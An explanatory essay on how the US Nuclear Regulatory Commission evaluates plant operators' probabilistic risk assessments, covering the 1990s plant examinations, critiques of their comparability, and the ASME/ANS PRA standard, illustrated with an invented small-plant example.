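# How Nuclear Regulators Judge Plant Operators' Own Risk Models, and Whether the Method Suits AI

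## What a plant risk model is and why the regulator must judge it

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model of a nuclear power plant that lists the ways an accident could unfold and estimates how often each would occur. Many countries call it a probabilistic safety assessment. In the United States, the company that holds a plant's operating licence, the licensee, builds a PRA of the plant and revises it as the plant changes. When the licensee wants to change a term of its licence, it can support the request with results from the PRA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, then has to decide how far to trust the licensee's calculation.

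For most of its history the NRC has regulated by what it calls the deterministic approach. Its staff choose a fixed set of accidents, assume they happen, and require equipment that can handle them with a safety margin. A PRA covers a much wider set of accidents, including ones in which several safety systems fail together, and estimates how often each would occur. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) is an NRC report for readers who doubted such models after the Fukushima accident. It describes a PRA as answering three questions: which accidents are possible, how probable each one is, and how much harm it would do. It adds that a PRA is not a prediction. If a plant has an accident that was very unlikely according to its PRA, that alone does not prove the PRA wrong, just as rolling a double six does not prove that the dice are loaded.

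### A small plant with invented numbers

Analysts begin with initiating events, which are disturbances that interrupt a plant's steady operation and require its safety systems to respond, such as a broken pipe or the loss of electricity from the grid. For each one, they draw an event tree, a diagram that traces the accident forward in time and branches wherever a system or a person either does the job or fails. Every path ends in a safe plant or a damaged core. To find the probabilities at a branching point, they draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a whole system and works backward through AND and OR gates to the individual faults that could cause it, such as a valve that sticks or a breaker that fails to close.

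The plant that follows is illustrative. Every number in it is an invention, and a real PRA contains thousands of accident sequences.

A reactor core keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and pumps have to carry that heat away. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.04 times a year, or once every 25 years on average. It has two diesel generators, and either can run the cooling pumps on its own. Each fails with probability 0.05 when needed. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the core, but that pump also fails with probability 0.05. If it does, the core overheats.

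The two diesels are the same make, the same crew services them, and they may burn fuel from the same delivery, so one bad batch of fuel or one faulty procedure can disable both. Analysts call this common-cause failure. Suppose each diesel fails with probability 0.05, and 4% of its failures also disable the other. A shared failure then has probability 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002. Each diesel fails by itself with probability 0.048, so the chance that both do so by coincidence is 0.048 × 0.048, or about 0.0023. The total probability of losing both is about 0.0043, compared with 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 if their failures were independent.

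| After the loss of outside power | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel runs | 0.04 × 0.9957 | 0.04 (nearly all cases) |
| Both diesels fail, the steam pump works | 0.04 × 0.0043 × 0.95 | 0.00016 |
| Both diesels fail, the steam pump fails: core damage | 0.04 × 0.0043 × 0.05 | 0.0000086 |

The bottom row is the plant's core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of severe fuel-damage accidents per reactor per year. It is about 9 in a million. Without the common-cause term, it would be 0.04 × 0.0025 × 0.05, or 5 in a million, so an analyst who forgot that diesels can fail together would understate the CDF by about 40%.

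The trees include human errors as well as equipment failures. The NRC's guide for accepting licensees' models is *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), known in the industry as Regulatory Guide 1.200. Under it, analysts have to look for mistakes made before an accident that disable a system unnoticed, such as a technician forgetting to reopen a valve, and for actions operators must take during the accident. They give each possible human failure a human error probability, which should fit the conditions of the particular accident and allow for one mistake making the next more likely. In the small plant, part of the steam pump's 0.05 might come from the crew failing to take over the pump by hand when its automatic controls lose power.

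### How far the model reaches

A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage. A Level 2 PRA also covers whether the containment, the heavy structure around the reactor, holds, and how much radioactive material escapes and when. A Level 3 PRA adds the effects on people and land outside the plant. Most licensing work in the United States uses Level 1 and part of Level 2, because the NRC relies on two numbers, CDF and large early release frequency (LERF). LERF is the yearly frequency of accidents in which radioactive material escapes quickly, before emergency measures can protect people nearby. If the containment of the small plant failed early in one core damage accident out of ten, its LERF would be a little under 1 in a million.

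The NRC's safety goals say that, for people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed a thousandth of the prompt fatality risk they already run from other causes. The agency applies the same fraction to cancer deaths. Siu and colleagues explain that LERF serves as the proxy for prompt deaths and CDF for cancer deaths, because estimating the deaths directly with a Level 3 calculation is much more work.

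Models also differ in the range of causes they cover. The NRC sorts causes into hazard groups, each with its own methods and data: internal events (such as equipment failures), internal floods, internal fires, earthquakes, high winds, external floods, and any other hazard too complicated for a simple estimate. Analysts usually build the internal events model first and adapt it for the others, sometimes drastically. An earthquake may bring down the power lines and damage both diesels in the same minute, so failures that were unlikely and separate in the internal events model become likely and linked. The plant's operating state matters too, since a reactor being refuelled has different equipment available from one at full power.

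The base PRA models all this for the plant as it actually is, before anyone considers a particular request. Analysts use all of it, or the relevant part, whenever they need a risk estimate.

### Three ways for the number to be wrong

The event and fault trees behind the CDF already account for chance, such as whether a diesel generator starts when needed, which is partly luck. The remaining uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which the NRC's 2017 guidance on uncertainty in PRAs divides into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

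Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the input values. Serious failures are rare, so many inputs are based on little data. If the true common-cause share in the small plant were 2%, its CDF would be about 7 in a million, and at 10% it would be about 14 in a million. Analysts therefore give each input a probability distribution and pass the distributions through the model. Multiplying average inputs instead can understate the risk. If the evidence makes failure rates of 2% and 8% equally likely for diesels of this type, the average is 5%. But the true rate is the same for both machines, so the average chance of two independent failures is (0.02² + 0.08²) / 2 = 0.0034, well above the 0.0025 that comes from squaring the average.

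Model uncertainty arises when experts have several reasonable ways to represent something and don't agree on which is right. The NRC's examples include how the seals on a reactor coolant pump behave once they lose cooling, and whether a plant needs one pump or two to survive a given accident. This kind of uncertainty can outweigh all the others. Suppose one diesel in the small plant could not carry the load after all, so the plant needed both. The AND gate in the fault tree becomes an OR gate, power fails whenever either diesel does, and the CDF rises from 9 in a million to about 190 in a million. Refining the 0.05 would not have revealed this. Analysts usually choose one model, then test whether a credible alternative would change the decision.

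Completeness uncertainty comes from what the analysts left out. They know about some omissions, such as a missing model for earthquakes or for accidents during shutdown. They can fill these gaps, or show with a deliberately pessimistic calculation that they are too small to matter. The small plant's model leaves out fires, and a single kind of fire that disabled all the plant's cooling once in 100,000 years would add 10 in a million a year to the total, more than doubling it. Other omissions go unnoticed, and no calculation can bound them, so the NRC relies on safety margins and other protections outside the model.

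### What licensees want the model for

In August 1995 the commissioners who head the NRC set out its general position on PRA in a policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*. They committed the agency to using PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA was to complement the deterministic rules and support defence in depth, the principle that safety should never depend on a single barrier or system. The commissioners wanted the agency to use PRA to remove unnecessary conservatism from existing requirements and, where appropriate, to justify new ones, but existing rules would remain binding until the agency changed them. They asked for evaluations "as realistic as practicable", with supporting data open to the public. They reserved the safety goals for decisions about new requirements on plants in general,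 so a licensee could not claim relief simply because its own plant met them.

The commissioners acknowledged weak spots in the models, particularly errors of commission, where an operator does the wrong thing rather than failing to do the right one, and the influence of management on human reliability. They hoped better models would soon cover both, but in 2017 the NRC still listed organisational factors among the things that PRAs typically omit.

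Seventeen organisations and companies commented on the draft. One thought the policy leaned towards deregulation, and another feared it would add a layer of regulation on top of the old one. PRA findings have led to both more and less regulation. According to Siu and colleagues, they prompted the 1988 rule that requires plants to withstand a complete loss of alternating current, the accident in the small plant above. They also led the NRC to drop some requirements for controlling combustible gas after an accident. The policy did not require any licensee to use a PRA. The NRC could impose that requirement only through formal rulemaking, as it later did for newly licensed reactors.

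For plants already running, the use of PRA in licence changes is mostly voluntary. Licensees often use it to request changes to completion times, the periods within which a plant must finish work on safety equipment that is out of service. Others ask for longer intervals between equipment tests, or for a pipe inspection programme that concentrates on the welds that matter most to risk. Under one federal rule, a licensee can sort its equipment by importance to safety and relax the special quality requirements on items that contribute little. Under another, it can replace the standard fire protection rules with a programme that draws on a fire PRA. The NRC notes on its web page *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* that extending a diesel's permitted outage may need only part of the base PRA, while sorting equipment by importance may need all of it.

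### The regulator's difficulty

Suppose the small plant's licensee may now have one diesel out for repair for 3 days, asks for 14, and expects to use the full time once a year. During the repair, a loss of outside power leaves only the other diesel and the steam pump, and the CDF is 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 100 in a million per year. Eleven extra days at that rate, instead of the normal 9 in a million, add a little under 3 in a million to the year's total. The NRC compares this increase with numerical limits and also weighs engineering considerations outside the PRA. If the licensee's analysts had put the steam pump's failure probability at 0.02 instead of 0.05, the increase would drop to about 1 in a million, and the request would look much easier to grant.

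The licensee chose that number. It built the model, and its engineers know where the cables run, how the crews train and what has broken recently far better than any reviewer in the NRC's offices. The licensee also benefits from a low result, because a longer repair window can spare it a costly shutdown. Even an honest engineer with two defensible figures for a pump has little reason to keep looking after writing down the more convenient one.

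Licensees have their own reasons to want an accurate model. They typically use their PRAs to manage risk during everyday maintenance, and they would lose the plant in a core damage accident. But these reasons are weakest for accidents that nobody expects in the plant's lifetime, which make up most of what a PRA covers.

Operating experience cannot settle the matter either. A CDF of 9 in a million implies one accident in more than 100,000 years of operation, and no plant will run long enough to confirm or refute that. After Fukushima, several analysts estimated accident rates directly from the world's record of accidents. Siu and colleagues object that this treats every plant as interchangeable, when risk depends heavily on the details of each design and site. The objection is a good one, and it also means that a regulator cannot check one plant's figure against another's. Confidence in a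 PRA has to come from its parts. Siu and colleagues point to failure data for individual components, reviews of the model, and inspections and studies of near misses that have exposed modelling errors.

The 1995 commenters disagreed about how strict those reviews should be. One complained that the industry was applying PRA without consistent standards and urged the NRC to demand rigorous ones. Another warned that strict conformity to detailed standards would do harm. The NRC answered that it would require "PRA quality commensurate with the proposed application", but did not say how to measure it. Licensees had already studied their plants for weak points at the NRC's request, but the NRC conceded that these studies did not yet give a complete basis for regulatory decisions.

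## Why the first plant risk studies were hard to compare

The Individual Plant Examinations, the plant studies that fell short in 1995, gave the NRC a core damage frequency (CDF) for nearly every reactor in the country within a few years. Plants of the same design often reported very different figures, and nobody could tell from the figures alone whether the differences came from the plants or only from the analysts' choices.

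### What the NRC asked for

In 1985 the commissioners concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk to the public. But licensees that already had PRAs kept finding weaknesses peculiar to their own plants, some of them cheap to fix. So in November 1988 the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities*, known in the industry as Generic Letter 88-20, asked every licensee to search its plant for such weaknesses and report the results.

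The NRC wanted each licensee to understand how severe accidents behave, to learn which ones were most likely at its plant and roughly how often they would happen, and to make changes where necessary. It urged licensees to use their own engineers as far as possible, so that the lessons would reach the plant's procedures and training. None of these aims required results to be comparable across plants.

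Licensees could choose their method. They could build a PRA to at least Level 1 and add an analysis of the containment, following any of three published guides. They could also use a simpler method developed by the industry, or propose another systematic method for NRC staff to approve. Every licensee chose a PRA, according to *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000), a critique from the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists. The studies covered internal events and internal floods at full power. The NRC postponed fires, earthquakes and other external causes to a separate programme.

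Licensees sent the NRC their results and kept the underlying analysis on file for the life of the licence. The agency also asked them to arrange a review by company staff who had not worked on the analysis.

### What the staff's approval meant

For each submittal, the staff asked whether the licensee's method could have found the plant's vulnerabilities. Contractors did the basic review, checking that the information was complete and that the results were reasonable for a plant with that design and history. A board of NRC staff and consultants audited their work. In March 1996 the agency's executive director told the commissioners that the staff had finished 45 of 75 reviews and had concluded in 42 of them that the licensee met the intent of the 1988 letter (Taylor 1996, *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs*). The staff could not conclude this for Dresden, Quad Cities and Zion, and it extended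 its work to cover revised studies.

Reviewers who found that a study met the intent were judging the licensee's search for weak points. They could question the licensee about odd results, but they did not have the full model, and their approval did not certify the CDF. The commissioners do not seem to have treated approval as certification either. In April 1995, with many approvals already issued, they asked the staff to consider how to evaluate the validity of PRAs and compare them. Taylor replied that the submittals would show where and why the studies were inconsistent, and that the staff was using those lessons to write guidance on acceptable PRAs.

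### How far apart the results were

*Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, by Camp, Dingman and colleagues, analysed all 75 submittals, which covered 108 reactor units. Of these, 35 were boiling water reactors, which boil water in the core. The other 73 were pressurized water reactors, which keep the core's water under pressure and make steam in separate steam generators.

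Boiling water reactors had lower reported CDFs on average than pressurized water reactors. They have more systems for pumping water into the core, and their crews can more easily lower the pressure so that low-pressure pumps can take over. But the two groups overlapped a lot, and all but a few boiling water reactors had CDFs within a factor of ten of one another. Among pressurized water reactors, Westinghouse's three-loop plants generally had the highest CDFs and Babcock & Wilcox's plants the lowest. The gap between those two averages was about as wide as the spread within either group, so a plant's design was a rather weak guide to its CDF.

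For most plants no single accident dominated. Station blackout, the power failure in the small plant above, was a major contributor for both reactor types, as were transients (disturbances without an initial pipe break) followed by other failures. Loss-of-coolant accidents mattered much more at pressurized water reactors. Support systems such as cooling water, electrical power, ventilation and compressed air affected all of these accidents, because one support system failure can disable several safety systems at once. Licensees designed their support systems very differently, and Camp and colleagues thought this explained much of the variation. The rest came from modelling assumptions and the data analysts used.

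### One family of reactors

The two kinds of difference mix in General Electric's third and fourth generations of boiling water reactor, known as the BWR 3/4 group. The group's 15 submittals covered 21 units, and their CDFs varied more than those of any other group of boiling water reactors.

In a station blackout, these plants depend on steam-driven pumps whose controls run on batteries, so the core loses cooling when the batteries run down. Taylor reported battery lives from 2 hours at Brunswick to 14 hours at Pilgrim. Batteries lasted longer at plants whose crews would switch off inessential equipment. Plants with more than four hours of battery life had markedly lower blackout CDFs, because the crew had longer to restore power. The number of diesel generators also varied, usually from two to four per unit. Fermi 2 had a gas turbine too, without which its estimated blackout CDF would have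 been more than ten times higher. For blackouts, Taylor judged that these real differences in design and operation generally affected the estimates more than differences in modelling did.

Analysts had more freedom in modelling accidents in which the core still receives water but the containment cannot get rid of the heat. The heat collects in a large pool inside the containment, and the emergency pumps may fail because the pool gets too hot or steam fills the pump rooms. Some analysts assumed that the pumps always failed in these conditions, while others assumed that they were unaffected. Some of this disagreement reflected differences in the plants' pumps or venting procedures, but some reflected engineering judgement where nobody had analysed the particular plant.

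Most plants in the group could also vent the containment through a strengthened pipe, but not every licensee included the vent in its model. The Fermi 2 licensee calculated that its total CDF would be ten times higher without venting, so leaving the vent out of the model would have raised the estimate tenfold for the same plant.

The analysts for Susquehanna, a two-unit plant in Pennsylvania, went to the other extreme and left out common-cause failure of the diesels, which made up about 40% of the small plant's CDF. The omission matters more as the number of diesels grows. Suppose a plant has four diesels, any one of which is enough, and each fails with probability 0.05. If the failures are independent, all four fail with probability 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. If one failure in a hundred disables all four, the probability of losing them together is at least 0.01 × 0.05, or 500 in a million,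 about 80 times as high.

Susquehanna also had the lowest estimated probability of any boiling water reactor that operators would fail to lower the reactor's pressure. Camp and colleagues call the value an outlier and trace it to the licensee's method, which produced similarly low values for many other actions. They also mention, without naming it, a two-unit plant in the group whose CDF was considerably lower than the rest. Susquehanna is a likely candidate, and if so, a good part of its apparent safety came from the modelling.

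### Pump seals and human errors

The same difficulty appeared in comparisons between manufacturers. In a pressurized water reactor, the seals around the shafts of the main coolant pumps may leak when they lose cooling. The plant then needs to replace the lost water, and during a blackout it may have no pump able to do so. Analysts at Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering plants generally assumed such leaks were less likely, because most of those plants had seals that the industry believed to be less prone to damage. This is partly why their blackout and transient results were lower than those for Westinghouse plants. The seals do differ in design, but how much less likely this made a leak was a modelling judgement.

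Some older boiling water reactors have an isolation condenser, which cools the reactor by condensing its steam and returning the water. Licensees of these plants reported lower frequencies for some accidents, partly because the condensers seemed more reliable than the steam-driven pumps that replaced them in later designs. But some had ignored possible recirculation pump seal leaks that would make the condenser useless.

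Human error values were the clearest example of hard-to-compare numbers, and Camp and colleagues looked closely at one action. When a boiling water reactor loses its high-pressure pumps, the pressure has to drop before the low-pressure pumps can deliver water. Automatic equipment can lower it, but most plants' emergency procedures tell operators to block that equipment and lower the pressure manually. Accident combinations that included a failure of this action accounted for 1% to 44% of core damage frequency, depending on the plant.

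Even leaving out the extremes, the submitted probabilities for this failure differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100. Much of that variation had a reasonable explanation. At Cooper, for example, a low value applied to a slow accident in which operators had up to four hours to act, while the high values at Peach Bottom and Limerick were for unusual cases. The low values at several other plants had no clear explanation.

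Similar estimates from different plants would not have shown that they were accurate, either. If two licensees both assume that their crews and procedures are average, and both allow for the time available, they will get similar probabilities without examining either crew. Camp and colleagues concluded that many licensees had not done high-quality human reliability analysis, so even unremarkable values might be wrong for their plants.

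### What the search achieved

As a search for weak points, the programme worked well. Nearly all the BWR 3/4 licensees had planned or made changes that would help in a station blackout. Taylor lists dedicated lines to other sources of outside power, extra diesels, links between electrical buses, and pipework and procedures for using the fire pumps to cool the core. A few licensees calculated the benefit:

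| Plant | Change | Fall in blackout CDF |
|---|---|---|
| Monticello | Battery life from 4 to 6 hours | 28% |
| Monticello | Small diesel to power the battery chargers | 68% |
| Cooper | Battery life from 4 to 8 hours | 38% |

Most licensees did not calculate how much their plant improvements would change core damage frequency (CDF), and the CDFs they reported generally left the improvements out. Many of the published figures were therefore for plants that the owners were already changing.

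### Fires, earthquakes and floods

In June 1991 the NRC asked for a companion study of external causes, the Individual Plant Examination of External Events. Despite its name, it covered fires inside the plant as well as earthquakes, high winds, floods, and accidents in transport or at nearby facilities. The NRC's summary, *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002), says the staff judged whether each licensee's process could find vulnerabilities and lead to worthwhile improvements, but did not try to validate or verify the results.

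These studies were even less useful for comparing plants. In its 2001 letter *Draft NUREG-1742, "Perspectives Gained from the Individual Plant Examination of External Events"*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advises the NRC on reactor safety, said the programme had improved safety and broadly met its aims. But most licensees had used screening methods, which set aside causes that look unimportant without estimating the risk from those that remain. The committee concluded that most of the studies could not support risk-informed decisions. The studies did confirm earlier findings that fires and earthquakes contribute substantially to risk. Their human error probabilities had no strong technical basis either, although the outcome of some of the most important accidents depended on crews starting equipment by hand.

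### The Union of Concerned Scientists' criticism

In August 2000 Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer, argued that the NRC had asked for accident calculations without setting any minimum standard for them. Licensees defined core damage differently, some by the water level in the reactor vessel and others by the temperature or oxidation of the metal tubes that hold the fuel. In 1998 the NRC acknowledged that it still had not written a formal standard for PRAs or endorsed an industry one.

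To show the effect, Lochbaum compared plants that ought to have had similar results.

| Plants | What they share | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| Callaway and Wolf Creek | One standard Westinghouse design, built from the same blueprints | Core damage after a flood in the same numbered room is 10 times likelier at Callaway, and after a small pipe break 20 times |
| Indian Point 2 and 3 | Westinghouse design, neighbouring sites, different owners | Total CDF 27% higher at unit 3 |
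| Sequoyah and Watts Bar | Westinghouse design, same owner | CDF of 1 in 26,525 years at Sequoyah; 1 in 3,030 at Watts Bar, later recalculated as 1 in 12,500 |

Callaway and Wolf Creek are the strongest evidence, because they share blueprints and so differ little in design. The Indian Point gap is too small to prove much, because changing one uncertain input in the small plant above, the share of diesel failures that are common-cause, moved its CDF by more. Unit 3's owner said the two studies had divided the work differently between event trees and fault trees.

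Watts Bar's first figure was about nine times Sequoyah's (Lochbaum's summary gives 13, but his own figures do not support that). After the Tennessee Valley Authority, which owns both plants, recalculated, the ratio was about two. Lochbaum accused it of adjusting the model until the result fell below the NRC's safety goal. But he did not identify the inputs it had changed, and a recalculation can also remove real errors. Still, by March 1996 the staff had accepted both plants' studies as meeting the intent of the 1988 letter, which shows how little its approval revealed about a plant's CDF.

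His fourth example was the backup system that stops the nuclear reaction in a boiling water reactor if the control rods fail. Susquehanna's licensee estimated the system's chance of failure at 1 in 16,666. Lochbaum calculated that, if this held for all 35 American boiling water reactors and each tested its system between once a month and once a quarter, the country would see one failure every 40 to 119 years. A quick search of NRC records turned up three plants that had reported the system out of action within a period of less than two years. One was Susquehanna, and at another, Big Rock Point, the system had been useless for at least 13 years. These reports are hard to reconcile with 1 in 16,666, although three are too few to give a failure rate and only one came from the plant whose figure he was testing.

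Lochbaum also said that all the studies wrongly assumed that plants complied with their safety rules, that their designs contained no errors, and that equipment did not wear out with age. Yet licensees reported 1,473 violations in 1997, and the NRC had counted 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994. At a 1999 briefing, the NRC's head of research acknowledged to its chairman that the models did not account for design errors and called this a recognised weakness. Lochbaum was more worried that the NRC was letting licensees cut back tests and inspections based on such models, and he wanted it to stop until the models improved.

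### The replies

In *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards rejected the charge that the NRC was using PRAs to increase the danger to the public. The committee said a PRA was only one input to a decision, alongside conventional engineering analysis, defence in depth and monitoring after a change.

The committee objected that Lochbaum had counted violations and design errors without asking how much they mattered. In a recent NRC study, about 8% of the design violations from 1990 had some safety significance, and only about 1% of those from 1998. This is a fair answer to the raw totals, but it does not address undiscovered design errors that disable a safety system, which a PRA would miss. On ageing, the committee pointed to inspection programmes that had kept failure rates in line with the values in the models.

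The committee's answer on similar plants was less convincing. It said that sister plants often differ, citing St. Lucie in Florida, where the two units have different fuel assemblies and numbers of control rods. But St. Lucie was not one of Lochbaum's pairs, and the explanation does little to explain the results for Callaway and Wolf Creek. The committee conceded that the team of analysts and its approach also affect the results, and it expected a quality standard to reduce that effect.

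The committee also agreed with Lochbaum that PRAs needed minimum standards, which engineering societies were already writing, and that the 1990s submittals were by then substantially out of date. Lochbaum had to use them because the updated PRAs were not public, and the committee told the NRC to correct that. It acknowledged that deficient PRAs existed, but thought it very doubtful that they would be used in regulatory decisions, because the staff examined a model more closely the more a decision depended on it.

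Later rules met Lochbaum's first demand, a minimum standard, most directly. The engineering societies produced the ASME/ANS PRA standard, and the NRC built Regulatory Guide 1.200 around judging models against it. Human error analysis, which Camp and colleagues found so uneven, now has written requirements. The NRC did not accept Lochbaum's demand that every licensee calculate the harm to people outside the plant, and it did not suspend risk-informed licence changes while the standard was being written.

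Standards have not brought licensees' risk estimates into agreement with the NRC's. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Then and Now*, compared the two for ten of the most serious safety violations since 2000. On average the licensee's estimate was 12.7% of the NRC's, and in the closest case it was half. The sample exaggerates the gap because a violation receives one of the NRC's two highest ratings only if the agency's final estimate is high, which excludes cases where the licensee persuaded the staff to lower its estimate below that level. Even so, the licensee's estimate was lower in all ten cases.

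## What the ASME/ANS standard requires

The minimum standard that Lochbaum and the Advisory Committee both wanted came from two professional bodies, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). ASME released a tenth draft for comment in the spring of 1999. Its representatives told an NRC hearing in June 2000 that the draft had received 49 responses with well over 2,000 comments and suggestions. The first edition followed in 2002, and by 2022 the document had grown to 400 pages (Schroeder, 2022, *The Level 1 probabilistic risk assessment standard for nuclear power plant applications*).

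The standard covers a Level 1 PRA, and as much of Level 2 as an analyst needs to estimate LERF, for a reactor at power. The societies wrote it for operating light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as their coolant. Designers of newer light-water reactors can use it too, though ANS (2024) cautions that these designs may need revised or additional requirements.

Under Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC accepts compliance with the standard as one way for a licensee to show that its base PRA is good enough. The standard's "requirements" have no legal force of their own, and a licensee may propose another way.

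### How the requirements are arranged

Part 1 of the standard has general rules, including how to keep the model up to date, use expert judgement and arrange a peer review. Part 2 deals with internal events at power. Later parts deal with the other hazard groups, and one covers the screening of minor hazards. Because the models for other hazards build on the internal events model, a mistake in it can spread to all of them.

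Part 2 divides the work into technical elements. The small plant from the first section has something that belongs in each.

| Technical element | What the analysts have to establish | In the small plant |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Which disturbances can start an accident, and how often | Loss of outside power, 0.04 times a year |
| Success criteria | The least equipment that will keep the core cool | One diesel of the two, or the steam pump |
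| Accident sequences | The paths from the disturbance to a safe plant or a damaged core | Diesels fail, then the steam pump fails |
| Systems | How each system can fail, including through something it shares with others | Both diesels burn fuel from the same delivery |
| Data | The probability of each failure | 0.05 for each diesel, 4% of failures shared |
| Human reliability | What people might get wrong before and during the accident | The crew fails to take over the steam pump by hand |
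| Quantification | The total, its main contributors and its uncertainty | A CDF of 9 in a million per year |

Another element covers large early releases. Other hazards have their own elements. For earthquakes, analysts must estimate how often the ground will shake at each strength, how likely each piece of equipment is to fail at that strength, and how the plant would respond to the damage.

Each element has a few high-level requirements, which state its objectives in general terms and apply to every PRA. Under each of these are supporting requirements, which set the minimum an analyst must do to satisfy it. IE-A5, for example, is the fifth supporting requirement under high-level requirement A for initiating events. It concerns the search for plant systems whose failure could start an accident. In the small plant, this search might reveal that losing one cooling-water system would both shut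 down the reactor and overheat the diesels, which an analyst who considered only the grid would miss.

### Requirements without methods

The NRC notes that the standards "do not address how to meet the requirements". For instance, analysts must estimate the probability that a crew fails to act in time, but they can choose among several published methods of human reliability analysis. In 2022, the committee moved references to particular methods from the supporting requirements to explanatory notes, where they appear as one way to comply. The NRC neither approves nor disapproves of the documents that the 2009 edition cites.

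This is practical because a method that suits one plant design may not suit another. Methods also improve faster than a committee can revise a 400-page document. If the standard prescribed a particular fire calculation, it would need constant amendment, or plants would have to keep using an outdated method.

But it means two licensees can both comply and still get different answers. The NRC accepts that analysts may make different assumptions and remain consistent with the standard. Leaks from reactor coolant pump seals, which made the plant studies of the 1990s hard to compare, are still on the NRC's list of issues with no agreed model. But analysts now have to identify their choice as a source of uncertainty, justify it and assess its effect on the results. A reviewer can then see the assumption behind a low CDF, which was often impossible with the earlier submittals.

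### Capability categories

The standard grades many of its supporting requirements by capability category, because analysts can meet them more or less thoroughly. The categories differ in three ways: how much detail of the plant's design and operation the model includes, how far it uses the plant's own data instead of industry-wide data, and how realistically it represents the plant's response to an accident.

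Category I is the minimum needed to count as having done the analysis. Category II is the minimum for current good practice, which the NRC defines as practices that are widely adopted in the industry, shown to be technically sound in public analyses, and accepted by the agency. Editions before 2022 also had a more demanding Category III. A PRA is graded separately on each supporting requirement, so it can be Category II for its diesel data and Category I for some human error estimates.

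The grade a licensee needs depends on its request. The NRC expects Category II to be enough for most applications and allows Category I for some requirements. Occasionally even good practice is not enough. For example, analysts do not normally include pipe failures in a base PRA, but a licensee that wants to inspect its pipes less often has to add them.

### One requirement at two grades

For the small plant's diesels, the most important attribute is what the NRC calls "the use of plant-specific information versus generic information". The data element's requirement on estimating failure probabilities shows how the two grades differ. All the plant numbers below are invented.

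At Category I, an analyst can use an industry average for an ordinary diesel. The NRC publishes such averages for use in its own plant models, each with a probability distribution that reflects its uncertainty. If the average for this type of diesel is 0.05, the analyst need only enter that number and cite the source.

At Category II, the analyst also has to use the plant's own record if the diesel is significant to the result. Under the tests the NRC recommends, an event is significant if it figures in more than 0.5% of the CDF, or if the CDF would more than double if the event were certain to happen. The diesels pass both tests. Independent failure of one diesel accounts for a little over half of the small plant's CDF, and if one diesel were certain to fail, the CDF would rise from 9 in a million to 100 in a million.

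The plant tests each of its two diesels once a month, which gives 120 starts in five years. Suppose 10 failed. The raw rate is 0.083, but some of that could be bad luck, so the analyst combines the plant's record with the industry's using Bayes' rule. If the industry data, given its spread, carries the same weight as 2 failures in 40 starts, the combined estimate is (2 + 10) / (40 + 120), or 0.075. If the plant had seen only 2 failures in its 120 starts, the estimate would be 4/160, or 0.025.

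The table shows how this affects the licensee's request from the first section, to have a diesel out of service for 14 days instead of 3. The common-cause share stays at 4% of each diesel's failures.

| Basis for the diesel's failure probability | Probability | CDF per year | Added by the 11 extra days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I, industry average | 0.05 | 9 in a million | 2.8 in a million |
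| Category II, 10 failures in 120 starts | 0.075 | 16 in a million | 4.0 in a million |
| Category II, 2 failures in 120 starts | 0.025 | 3 in a million | 1.4 in a million |

Category I is therefore not a cautious grade. It understates the risk at a plant with unreliable diesels and overstates it at a plant with reliable ones, and readers cannot tell from the result which kind of plant it is. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, similarly describes the aim of data analysis as giving the model as much of the plant's own history as possible, or well-founded industry information (EPRI, 2013).

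Even a simple calculation like this depends on other supporting requirements. The analyst has to define the component's boundary, meaning which parts count as "the diesel". If the industry's figures count a failed output breaker as a diesel failure, and the plant's fault tree also has the breaker as a separate event, the model counts the breaker's failures twice. If neither includes the breaker, the model omits those failures.

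The other two attributes, level of detail and realism, also affect how an analyst models the diesels. The analyst can treat each diesel as a single block or model its fuel supply, cooling and starting system separately. The single block is simpler, but the model still has to show any support system both diesels depend on, because the NRC treats such dependencies as part of the minimum level of detail. The analyst can also choose how realistic to be, either assuming a diesel has to run for a full day after every power failure or estimating how soon the grid is likely to come back.

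### When a requirement counts as met

Some requirements concern process, such as having a procedure for updating the model, and a licensee either meets them or doesn't. Technical requirements are harder to judge because analysts apply each one many times. A requirement for systems analysis applies to every system in the model, and a requirement for data may apply to hundreds of estimates.

The NRC's test is whether the failures are isolated or systematic. Suppose the small plant's PRA has 40 systems and the analysts defined component boundaries in 38. The requirement is met if the other two were oversights, but it would not be met if the analysts had defined no boundaries at all. Either way, the licensee has to fix each failure or show that it does not matter to the request, and document what it did.

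The NRC gives no percentage beyond a majority, so cases in the middle depend on judgement. The majority test also doesn't weigh failures by importance. If one of the two overlooked systems is the diesels, the model may be wrong where the request depends on it, even though the requirement counts as met. The main safeguard is the duty to deal with every individual failure, which makes the list of known defects more informative than the number of requirements met.

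### Editions since 2002

The standard began as separate documents. The foreword to ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) gives the history.

| Year | Edition |
|---|---|
| 2002 | ASME publishes a standard for internal events at power |
| 2003 and 2007 | ANS publishes standards for external hazards and for internal fires |
| 2008 | The two societies combine all three |
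| 2009 | Addendum A revises the combined standard |
| 2013 | Addendum B revises it again; the societies reaffirm it in 2018 |
| 2017 | A "case" offers alternative requirements for earthquakes |
| 2022 | A new edition replaces all earlier ones |
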